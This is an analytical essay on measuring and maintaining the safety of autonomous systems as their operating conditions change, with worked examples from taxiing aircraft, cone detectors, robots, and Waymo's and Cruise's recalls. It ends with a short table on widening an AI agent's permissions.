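*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) ties indicators to a model of how an accident develops. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from sensor images, and a conventional controller keeps it near the centreline. The accident to prevent is running off the side of the runway.

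In the model, a controller malfunction or obscured centreline markings can lead to an accident unless one of several barriers prevents it. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when its position estimates go wrong. The last barrier is emergency braking. The *integrity* of a barrier is the probability that it works when needed.

The failover barrier failed in 8 of 32 development tests, so its estimated integrity is 24/32 = 0.75. Denney and Pai represent this estimate with a beta distribution over the possible values, with a standard deviation of 0.075. To validate the barrier conservatively with service data, they set the target one standard deviation higher, at 0.825. They translate this target into at least 8 successes in 10 taxi operations.

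But eight out of ten is only 0.80, so matching the target would require nine. Ten operations are also a weak test. Under the eight-out-of-ten rule, a barrier with an integrity of 0.6 would pass about one time in six, and one exactly at the target would fail a quarter of the time.

Suppose the airport then wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, and operators let them stray further before the failover acts. In the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that standard because a new definition of failure would hide the effect of changing the barrier. Combining the old and new counts gives an integrity of (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 0.714. Denney and Pai also raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The estimated probability of running off the runway then rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000.

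Aviation safety managers usually sort risks into broad bands, and both figures fall in the "low" band, so the increase doesn't show. Denney and Pai therefore calculate the *risk ratio*, the current probability divided by the approved one. Here it is 2.39/1.60 = 1.49, so the accident has become about 49 per cent more likely. If the operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the approved figure, and no longer meets the safety target.

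No aircraft has left the runway at this point, and each change looked like a reasonable way to save time. Denney and Pai call this *practical drift* and compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit. Plotting the risk ratio over time can reveal the drift before an accident happens.

The example inconsistently counts the other six operations both as successes for the barrier and as operations in which the markings were visible and the barrier was not needed. If the aircraft needed the barrier only four times, the barrier failed every time, but if the aircraft needed it all ten times, obscured markings are more common than the update assumes. Either way, the risk ratio should be higher, at roughly 1.7 or 2.1 if the rest of the model stays the same. However, the apparent rise could be due to chance, because a barrier whose integrity was still 0.75 would have about a 22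 per cent chance of failing at least four times in ten.

Denney and Pai chose all these numbers for illustration. Their software includes a preliminary version of the method and can take data from simulations or sensors, but they report no results from real aircraft. The counts also apply to only one set of conditions. They can show that risk is rising on wet runways at dusk, but an airport that wanted to permit taxiing in a crosswind would have to start a new count.

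### A quicker response to bad news

Adding new counts to old ones gives a slow response when the old record is long. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deliberately use a faster rule. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are:

- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
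- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten successes without a failure give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

Herd and Heinemann tried the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. The monitor checks ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. The update first adds the new counts to the old ones. If there were violations, it then moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty.

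Suppose three of the ten frames are violations. Counting alone would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The disbelief for these ten frames is 3/12 = 0.25, and if the penalty removes that share of the belief, the belief drops to 0.72. Returning to 0.95 would then take more than 1,100 clean sets of ten frames. Herd and Heinemann start with some extra uncertainty, which makes recovery faster. The 0.72 is best read as an alarm level, because the size of the penalty is a design choice and not a measured probability.

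In the simulations, belief fell after violations and slowly recovered. A short night-time run left considerable uncertainty because it contained few frames. This is useful when an operator extends the operating envelope, because the uncertainty reflects how little is known about the new conditions. But the operator must keep a separate opinion for night driving, or thousands of daytime frames will make the uncertainty look small.

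The simulator also provides the position of every cone, which somebody on a real road would have to establish from other sensors or by reviewing video. The method also assumes that successive sets of frames are independent, but a car queuing at roadworks may misjudge the same cones for a whole minute.

### Rebuilding an argument from proofs

Some claims rest on mathematical proof instead of counts. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. A separate safety controller normally lets the robot drive at full speed. It slows the robot down if the radiation passes one threshold, and stops it until somebody retrieves it if the radiation passes a second. In the slow and stopped modes, the controller ignores the operator's commands.

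Abeywickrama and colleagues checked this controller with a program that explores every state a model can reach, and found, for example, that the controller never gets stuck. A second program calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area. If the site's managers require a larger battery reserve, an engineer edits that requirement, and a plug-in reruns the calculation and rebuilds the relevant part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the first program's results by hand.

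The demonstration used a model of an illustrative mission, and only the design stage of the method exists so far. In the planned later stages, engineers would reopen a claim when an assumption it depends on no longer holds, and would use cost estimates attached to each piece of evidence to decide what to redo first.

A proof covers every state in the model, including combinations that testers would never reach, so engineers can check a new patrol route before the robot drives it. However, the proof does not show that the model fits the new building. If a cold hall drains the battery twice as fast as the model assumes, the program will return the same favourable result until somebody measures the drain and corrects the model. Proving that the robot always stops at high radiation also does not show that stopping next to the source is a good idea.

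### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods measure things that people chose in advance. A detector of unfamiliar inputs looks for other changes by comparing the system's current inputs with its training data. One kind converts each image to a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the training images. Another compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction tends to be poor when the image is unlike those the detector learned from.

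*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such methods and distinguishes data outside the ODD from data that the model has not learned well. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered adequately. A detector that only measures distance from the training data may miss this last case.

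A detector can have a high accuracy score and still be of little use if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of those but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of familiar scenes. In 10,000 scenes it will raise about 500 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones. If the robot stops at every alarm, the mail room staff will soon ask to have the detector turned off.

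Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A robot may handle a new kind of bench well but hit a familiar one. The hardest inputs to detect are those that closely resemble the training data but mean something different. One method detected such images with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it first needed the names of the unfamiliar categories, which an operator often won't know.

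When the university first sends its robot out at night, a good detector will correctly raise constant alarms, because the training data did not cover darkness. Engineers can stop the alarms by retraining the detector on night scenes, but that does not make the robot better at seeing pedestrians. If the detector then raises no alarms, this shows only that the new conditions resemble the detector's training data, so the university still needs driving tests to find out whether the robot can handle them.

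Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use weather, light and speed to adjust their confidence in the obstacle detector of a self-parking car. They also have a program learn the limits of the car's ODD from simulated runs. People need to review such limits before a car relies on them, because the rules can conflict. Under the same light and fog conditions, one of their example rules puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it when less than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls an hour.

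### Handing over to a simpler component

In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches a complex component, often learned software, and gives control to a simpler, verified one before the system reaches a dangerous state. The nuclear robot's safety controller is an example. Hodge and colleagues describe another design, in which the monitor calculates every state the system could reach in the next few moments and switches to the simpler component if any is unsafe.

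This makes it safer to try software in new conditions. The university could use a new route planner at night, provided that the verified braking component also works in the dark. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for testing unusual cases without adding risk. But the backup also relies on assumptions that can go out of date.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot working near people. A person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot must keep a distance of 1.90 metres if it reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and allows 0.33 metres for errors and other margins. If it reacts 0.06 seconds later, brakes at only 1.2 metres per second squared and needs an extra 0.10 metres for sensor error, the required distance grows to 2.86 metres. A monitor that still uses the old figure would accept a distance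 of 2 metres, which is 0.86 metres too short.

The handover itself can be dangerous. The Department of Defense describes a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, carried out just before its flight tests. The analysts found 50 safety-critical issues that earlier reviews had missed, including ambiguous handover procedures and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for returning control to a human. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

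Interventions also leave gaps in the evidence. Suppose a robot completes 500 runs with no known harm, but 12 of them end when a person or a backup takes over. Nobody knows how those 12 would otherwise have ended, so Yang and colleagues report the share of runs that would have been harmful without the backup as a range, from 0 to 2.4 per cent. If all 12 count as failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.9 per cent. The 500 runs are good evidence about the software and its backup together, but weak support for removing the backup.

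### Testing after acceptance

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists *post-acceptance testing*, done during operations and maintenance, as one of its test strategies. It advises testers to monitor AI models after deployment to catch any decline and guide retraining, and to update the test data as conditions and threats change. It also advises officials to write down, before deployment, how much risk they accept and which range of behaviour is acceptable.

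Testers could give the campus robot two monthly tests of 50 crossings each. One always uses the same crossings, and the other uses a fresh sample from the campus as it is that month. If the robot still passes 49 of the fixed crossings but its score on the fresh ones falls from 48 to 41, the change is probably in the campus rather than the robot. If both scores fall, the testers should check the robot first.

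Yang and colleagues also measure how far a machine's work in service has moved from the work it was tested on. They call this *workload divergence*, which is the total variation distance between a test suite and a deployment. In their example, a fleet does four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Success rate | Share at release | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 25% |
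| C | 86% | 5% | 20% |
| D | 94% | 15% | 15% |

The divergence is ½ × (20 + 5 + 15 + 0) = 20 per cent. The overall success rate falls from 96.2 to 94.25 per cent, below a requirement of 95, although the robots' success rate at each task has not changed. Like that distance, the divergence does not show whether the new mix is easier or harder.

A new kind of task needs separate attention even if it is rare, because the existing record does not cover it, just as records of dry and rainy crossings did not cover snow. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that meets a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor, at night, on a wet floor. If such encounters begin in service, the hospital must decide whether to let the robot continue before it has evidence about them.

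Averages across sites can also hide problems. Success rates of 88, 86 and 72 per cent at three equally busy sites average 82 per cent, but an engineer should visit the third. The cause may be outside the operator's control. In one of the framework's examples, a lift gets new firmware, the cleaners change their product, and the wireless signal slowly weakens as other devices join the network. Requiring the building's managers to announce changes would catch only the firmware update, so somebody has to measure floor grip and signal strength regularly.

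Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how narrowly a system passes. In another example, the upper bound on a robot's rate of unsafe actions rises from 0.61 to 0.85 per cent, where the maximum allowed is 1 per cent. The robot still passes, but it has lost most of its margin. The framework is a proposal and these examples are hypothetical, so nobody yet knows how well its measures would predict problems in a real fleet.

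### When the indicators stay silent

An indicator that counts rare events has the same weakness as a short failure-free run. If the campus robot averages one dangerous failure per 100,000 crossings, it has an 80 per cent chance of going a year without one. If an update triples that rate, the chance is still 52 per cent.

Testers usually respond by measuring parts of the system that fail more often. The aircraft's failover barrier fails once in four tests, so a few dozen trials can reveal a large change. Suppose four barriers each fail once in 20 times. Testers can measure each of them in a few hundred trials, and if the barriers are independent, all four fail together only once in 160,000 times. But if fog makes all four fail at once in 1 case in 1,000, the true rate of joint failure is about 160 times higher, while each barrier's own failure rate looks almost normal.

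Denney and Pai accept that people have legitimate doubts about calculations with such rare events, and regard the risk ratio as a step towards avoiding them. An error that inflates both probabilities by the same factor cancels out in the ratio, but the error from omitting a cause may not. Fog, for example, may be common this year and absent from the approved baseline.

An indicator may also stay at zero because it is broken. Operators can test it by deliberately causing the event it is meant to record. For instance, they can feed recorded snowfall to a lorry's software in a way that should produce a miss, then check whether the miss appears in the log. Indicators don't cover accidents that nobody imagined. Reviews of near misses and detectors of unfamiliar inputs will catch some of these, but not all.

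### Moving the threshold

A badly chosen threshold can make a failing system appear to pass. The cone detector's monitor records a violation only if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. It would therefore never record one for a network that missed one cone in four in every frame. The belief would eventually settle close to 1, even though the network found only 75 per cent of the cones, compared with 96 per cent in the original tests. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning in real use.

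Owners can also change a threshold after a violation. Loba and colleagues expect this to happen fairly often early in service, when some of the first assumptions turn out to be wrong. If the weather stations counted sleet as snow, changing the indicator is right. But a company can also use the same procedure just to avoid parking its lorries.

The best protection is to set thresholds before the results arrive. Yang and colleagues apply this to software updates as well. The operator first runs the new software without letting it control anything, then installs it on a small part of the fleet, and compares it with the old version in every kind of situation. The operator then uses the thresholds to decide whether to update the rest of the fleet or restore the old version.

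A company can still choose lenient thresholds at the start, so the regulator should ask what each one would let through. The rule of 8 successes in 10, for example, would pass one in six barriers with an integrity of only 0.6. If a company changes a threshold, it should report results under both versions for a while. Nine missed snowfalls in 100 would then fail under the old limit of 5 and pass under the new limit of 10, and the regulator could see that the pass was due to the new limit rather than better performance.

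### Defending a decision already made

Suppose the lorry company has signed its winter contracts before anyone reports the nine missed snowfalls. Its engineers revise the safety case and conclude that the lorries can keep running. They correctly note that most of the missed snowfalls were short and that no lorry crashed. Without the contracts, they might have chosen quite different facts.

Loba and colleagues warn that people who collect evidence before writing the argument tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have. They link this bias to serious accidents, citing the official review of the fire that destroyed an RAF Nimrod aircraft. They also say that an operator should always have a valid argument after deployment. This is sensible, but it gives a company whose argument has just failed a reason to rewrite it quickly, when the company may need to stop the lorries first.

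One remedy is for the company to decide before the winter which results would make it park the lorries. Another is to have somebody argue the opposite case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments for the UK's defence science laboratory. They recommend looking for defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false or to doubt the support for it, and they include personal bias among the possible sources of doubt. A lorry that drove on through a blizzard is a reason of the first kind. A reason of the second kind would be that the lorries spent only a few hours in heavy snow, so the absence of a crash shows little.

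Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a *counter-case*, an argument that the claim is false. For the lorries, the counter-case might be that most of the misses happened at night and the new contracts add night journeys. The company would have to answer this objection before the lorries went out.

A counter-case is of little use if its author cannot see the raw data or works for the manager who signed the contracts. An outside author with full access would be better, though not every company will agree to that. A regulator can also look at what the company did after earlier violations. If it has revised its safety case twelve times and never restricted its lorries, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the company decided to keep them running unrestricted and then revised the case to justify that decision.

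## Driverless taxis in new cities, on motorways and in snow

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has taken its cars to new cities, faster roads and worse weather while repeatedly replacing the software that drives them. Outsiders can follow much of this because American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo recalls its taxis by sending them new software or restricting where they can go, without taking them to a garage.

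### Fifteen cities in six years

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. San Francisco followed in June 2024, Los Angeles in November 2024, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025. Waymo began offering public rides on motorways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

In July 2026 Waymo announced rides in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*). By August it was in 15 US cities (The Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*). By November it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Its freeway service had by then grown from three areas to five with the addition of Miami and Austin,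 according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), though Slashdot lists only the first three.

It made sense to start freeway rides in places where the cars already operated on city streets, because this changed the road type without also changing the city. But a car's record on city streets is only partial evidence of how it will perform on a freeway. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 106 metres from 65 mph. A car that recognises a row of cones early enough to stop on a city street may therefore recognise it far too late on a freeway.

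### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes a risk assessment for approving new driving software. Reviewers estimate the risk that would remain if the new version went into service, judge it against set criteria, and pass the result to the people who can approve the release. "Unreasonable" has no numerical definition, so the standard leaves much to those people's judgement.

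Waymo's recall reports describe what happens after approval. The company's Field Safety Committee reviews events from the road and can order a fix or restrict where the cars drive. A more senior Safety Board decides whether the problem requires a recall. Waymo releases new software to its fleet in stages.

The best-documented failure of a release concerns school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and filed with NHTSA, the company's cars stopped, but some drove off again too early. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes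 treated a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car.

Nobody had changed the feature that misbehaved. Porter and colleagues warned that a new module could have this downstream effect. A regression test with a stopped school bus would have exposed the fault only if the simulated bus caused the new prediction method to make the same mistake.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. The company says its own monitoring found it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on the same date, and the Austin school district reported 19 more, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The committee ordered a fix on 30 October, which reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations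 for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, when the roll-out was nearly complete. Releasing a fix in stages limits the damage if the fix is bad, but it leaves some cars driving with the known fault in the meantime.

The fix may not have worked. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars in November 2026, and most of the violations that prompted it happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

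### Learning to drive in snow

Waymo announced its winter programme in a blog post, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). To collect data, its cars first drove tens of thousands of miles in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, in conditions that ranged from a light dusting to a whiteout. Ice and banks of ploughed snow cause separate problems, so an ODD that only lists "snow" would be too vague to test against.

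Engineers then built software that distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road. When a car detects that its tyres have less grip, it drives more slowly and changes how it accelerates and brakes. It also shares what it finds, such as an icy bridge, with the other cars in the city. Heaters and automatic cleaners keep the sensors clear.

The third step is validation, which Waymo does by combining three methods. It simulates events too rare to wait for, such as the snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. On closed courses, engineers make the cars lose traction on ice. The cars have also driven on public roads in Detroit, Denver and Washington, D.C.

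The last step is to open service, with rules about the local conditions in which the cars may operate. A city's fleet might, for instance, keep running in a dusting of snow but stop for a blizzard. If Waymo enforces these rules well, it can open in a snowy city without claiming to handle every kind of snow. The coming winter will probably be the first in which many paying passengers in Denver depend on such rules.

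This sequence is reasonable and close to the staged licences that Tate and colleagues proposed, but the post gives no pass mark for any step. The snow mileage is also small compared with the more than 100 million miles that Waymo says its cars have driven without a human driver. If the cars drove 50,000 miles in snow, that is about one mile for every 2,000 in the total.

A full winter of service would not settle whether the taxis are safer than human drivers in snow either. A fleet of 100 taxis in Denver, each driving 150 miles on each of 20 snowy days, would cover 300,000 miles in snow. If human drivers there have four injury crashes per million miles in such weather, a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 30 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. The company would learn more, and sooner, from near misses and skids than from injuries.

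### The crash record

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Judging these percentages requires the mileage, the comparison group and the margin of error. Two earlier studies give a better idea of the evidence.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares the company's crashes, as reported to NHTSA, with those of human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, the taxis had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None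 of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common among the taxis.

In the other study, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found two liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, where they would have expected 26 from human drivers. Because there were only two claims, the size of the reduction is uncertain. If the claims are independent and the figure of 26 is accurate, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 72 and 99 per cent.

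Waymo staff took part in both studies, and the company supplied the mileage. But police, passengers and other drivers can report a crash or make a claim, so Waymo could not easily hide serious crashes. The results would have to be very wrong for Waymo's record on city streets to be bad.

Both studies ended before public freeway service began, so they provide almost no evidence about it. Waymo has also published crash rates by city, but a new city starts with hardly any evidence of its own. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a new city's taxis have one in their first million. The taxis' observed rate is 75 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 99 per cent lower to 39 per cent higher.

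Pooling miles from all domains narrows the uncertainty interval around the failure rate but can hide a serious problem. For example, if a fleet had 200 failures in its first 200 million miles, then five in 1 million miles in a new domain, the pooled rate would rise only from 1 to about 1.02 per million miles, even though the rate in the new domain was five times as high.

| | Miles | Failures | Failures per million miles |
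|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 200 million | 200 | 1.00 |
| New domain | 1 million | 5 | 5.00 |
| Pooled | 201 million | 205 | 1.02 |

The pooled rate rises by only 2 per cent, and chance alone commonly moves a count of about 200 by 7 per cent in either direction. The problem is clear from the new domain's own figures, because five or more failures would occur there less than one time in 250 if the old rate still applied. The pooled rate would not rise by 10 per cent until the new domain had produced about 26 failures.

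Freeways complicate the comparison further, because human drivers crash less often per mile on them than on city streets. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on streets and one on freeways, while a driverless fleet has 0.8 on streets and one on freeways. Over 100 million street miles and 50 million freeway miles, the fleet would have 130 injury crashes and human drivers would have 450. The company could truthfully advertise 71 per cent fewer injury crashes, even though its cars are no better than human drivers on freeways.

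### Roadworks on the freeway

The freeway problem that stopped Waymo in 2026 did not appear in its crash figures, because the company reported no collision or injury from the lane closures. The dates up to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones mainly from Potter and from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

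| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs |
| 20 April | Committee starts its review, which leads to limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | All driverless cars get new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service starts to resume |
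| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Public learns of the order, and Waymo's freeway pause is nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars, with no final remedy yet |

The June software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be among them. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let its remote staff help more. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later.

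The counts alone don't show whether the June fix helped. The filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The daily rates are similar, but if the fleet's freeway mileage had doubled between the two periods, the rate per mile would have roughly halved. The filing also mentions "other events" in the spring without counting them. Both periods begin with an incident or a run of incidents, which makes each look worse than an average month.

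The 13 spring entries were also clustered on three dates, so they are closer to three independent failures than to 13. With incidents on three dates in 38 days, Waymo would have needed about 38 consecutive days without an incident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such dates had become rarer.

The fleet may have achieved this. The autumn list starts 98 days after freeway service resumed, and if no car entered a closed lane in that time, the fix would have looked like a clear success. Eleven entries in the next 40 days would then suggest that something had changed, perhaps the type of roadworks, the number of cars or the software. California's DMV took the simpler view that the earlier corrections had failed, and called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

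The DMV's second reason was an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A video of the incident spread widely before the order became public.

### Flood water, dark signals and a hidden officer

Other problems arose in conditions that Waymo's evidence only partly covered. On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep, but drove on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's 2025 claim that its cars handled rain may well have been true, but it did not cover flooded roads.

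The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-based controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars. The company was still working on the permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked roads. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars' inability to cope without working traffic lights. Waymo, however, said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. It said that with the lights out across much of the city, these requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood waiting. If Waymo is right,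 a test with one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because the remote support failed when too many cars needed help at once.

The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and there was then a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, according to Claims Journal.

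| Problem | Did earlier evidence cover it? | How it came to light | Was the envelope narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Not with the new predictions | Company monitoring, the press, a school district | No restriction in the recall report |
| Power cut | Single dark signals, but not a whole district | Stranded cars | Yes, Waymo paused service |
| Flooded fast road | Rain, but apparently not deep water at speed | A car drove into the water | Yes, on the same day |
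| Freeway roadworks, spring | Apparently not well enough at freeway speed | Committee review of incidents | Yes, until late June |
| Freeway roadworks, autumn | After a fix, but not reliably | Incidents, police and the DMV | Yes, in California and then everywhere |
| Officer's hand signals | Probably not with the officer hidden | A collision | No reported restriction |

In three of these cases, the car appears to have detected at least part of the danger but prioritised something else. At the school bus, it stopped but then tried to get out of the bus's way. On the flooded road, it detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping. Some of the cars in the Bay Area drove between cones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Each of these priorities is sensible in some situations. A car with these faults could pass tests that check one rule at a time, so testers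 also need scenarios in which two rules conflict, such as a closed lane next to one with debris.

The same pattern makes it harder to predict failures from an ODD. An ODD may list buses, wet roads and cones, but it does not normally specify which of two correct reactions should take priority when the car meets two of these conditions at once.

### How Cruise lost its whole permission

In August 2023 California let Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet. In September Cruise reported that its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles.

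On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country two days later and then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. General Motors ended its funding for the taxi service in December 2024.

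Waymo lost its freeways but kept its city streets. One likely reason its case differed from Cruise's is technical. A permit can exclude roadworks on freeways, but a car may need to behave properly after a crash on any road at any hour, so narrower operating conditions would not have contained Cruise's fault.

The second is trust, because a regulator that narrows a permission relies on the company's evidence about the operations still allowed. The DMV no longer trusted Cruise's evidence, and Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash. Cruise's favourable collision rate was of little help, because a million miles of driving could not have shown how the software would behave after such an unusual crash, and because the figure came from Cruise itself.

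### Is a recall good news?

Critics say Waymo finds weaknesses in its system through accidents and near misses. Auto Connected Car's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) lists recalls over gates and chains, telephone poles, towed vehicles, school buses and floods, and calls the pattern reactive patching. Waymo presents the same recalls as proof that its safety process works. In the statement Wilkins quotes, the company calls the November filings "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it moves to more complex driving. According to Potter, it described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

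Developers will inevitably have to fix some problems after they appear. Koopman and Wagner expected a large fleet to meet unforeseen events, and relied on the developer to act on them before anyone died. By that standard, the developer responded well to the flood. The incident involved one empty car, and the developer imposed a restriction the same day and decided on a recall within the week.

The repeated failures are harder to defend. If the process works, a problem should become much rarer after its fix, but two of Waymo's most important fixes don't seem to have achieved this. The freeway restrictions are also less reassuring than they first appear, because Waymo imposed them in April, May and November, and twice it lifted them and cars then drove into closed lanes again. There were 24 known entries on at least six dates in one year, so "isolated" is a poor description.

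Crash studies still favour Waymo by a wide margin on city streets, but they don't show that its freeway service is safe. Driving at speed among road workers in closed lanes is dangerous, even though nobody was hurt in the first two dozen cases.

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no timetable, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The amount of evidence required should depend on how often a full fleet would encounter lane closures. If its cars passed 500 closed lanes a night, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a car entering a closed lane about every second night. If fifty supervised cars each passed ten closures a night, six nights without an error could rule out that rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 600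 error-free nights, so Waymo would have to rely heavily on simulation, and somebody would have to check that simulated cones, lorries and police cars cause errors as often as real ones do.

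## AI agents given more tools, access and time

A regulator can limit a driverless taxi to certain roads, speeds and weather, but limits on software have to be described differently. An *AI agent* here means a language model running in a loop. The model writes an instruction, a program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. The agent's operating envelope consists of the tools, data and time its owners allow it, the number of agents working together, and the amount of their work that a person approves.

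### An envelope made of settings

Suppose a university's mail room starts using an agent to answer emails about missing parcels. At first, the agent looks up each parcel in a tracking database and drafts a reply, and a clerk decides whether to send it. The mail room can expand what the agent is allowed to do in at least six ways.

| | First permission | Wider permission | What the old tests leave out |
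|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up parcels | Issue refunds | Refunds for parcels that did arrive |
| Permissions | One campus's records | Twelve campuses' records | Two students with the same name |
| Internet | None | Couriers' websites | Pages with false or hostile instructions |
| Length of task | One email | A week's backlog | Mistakes that build up over many steps |
| Cooperating agents | One | Five with a shared to-do list | One agent relying on another's error |
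| Human approval | Every reply | One reply in twenty | Replies that nobody reads |

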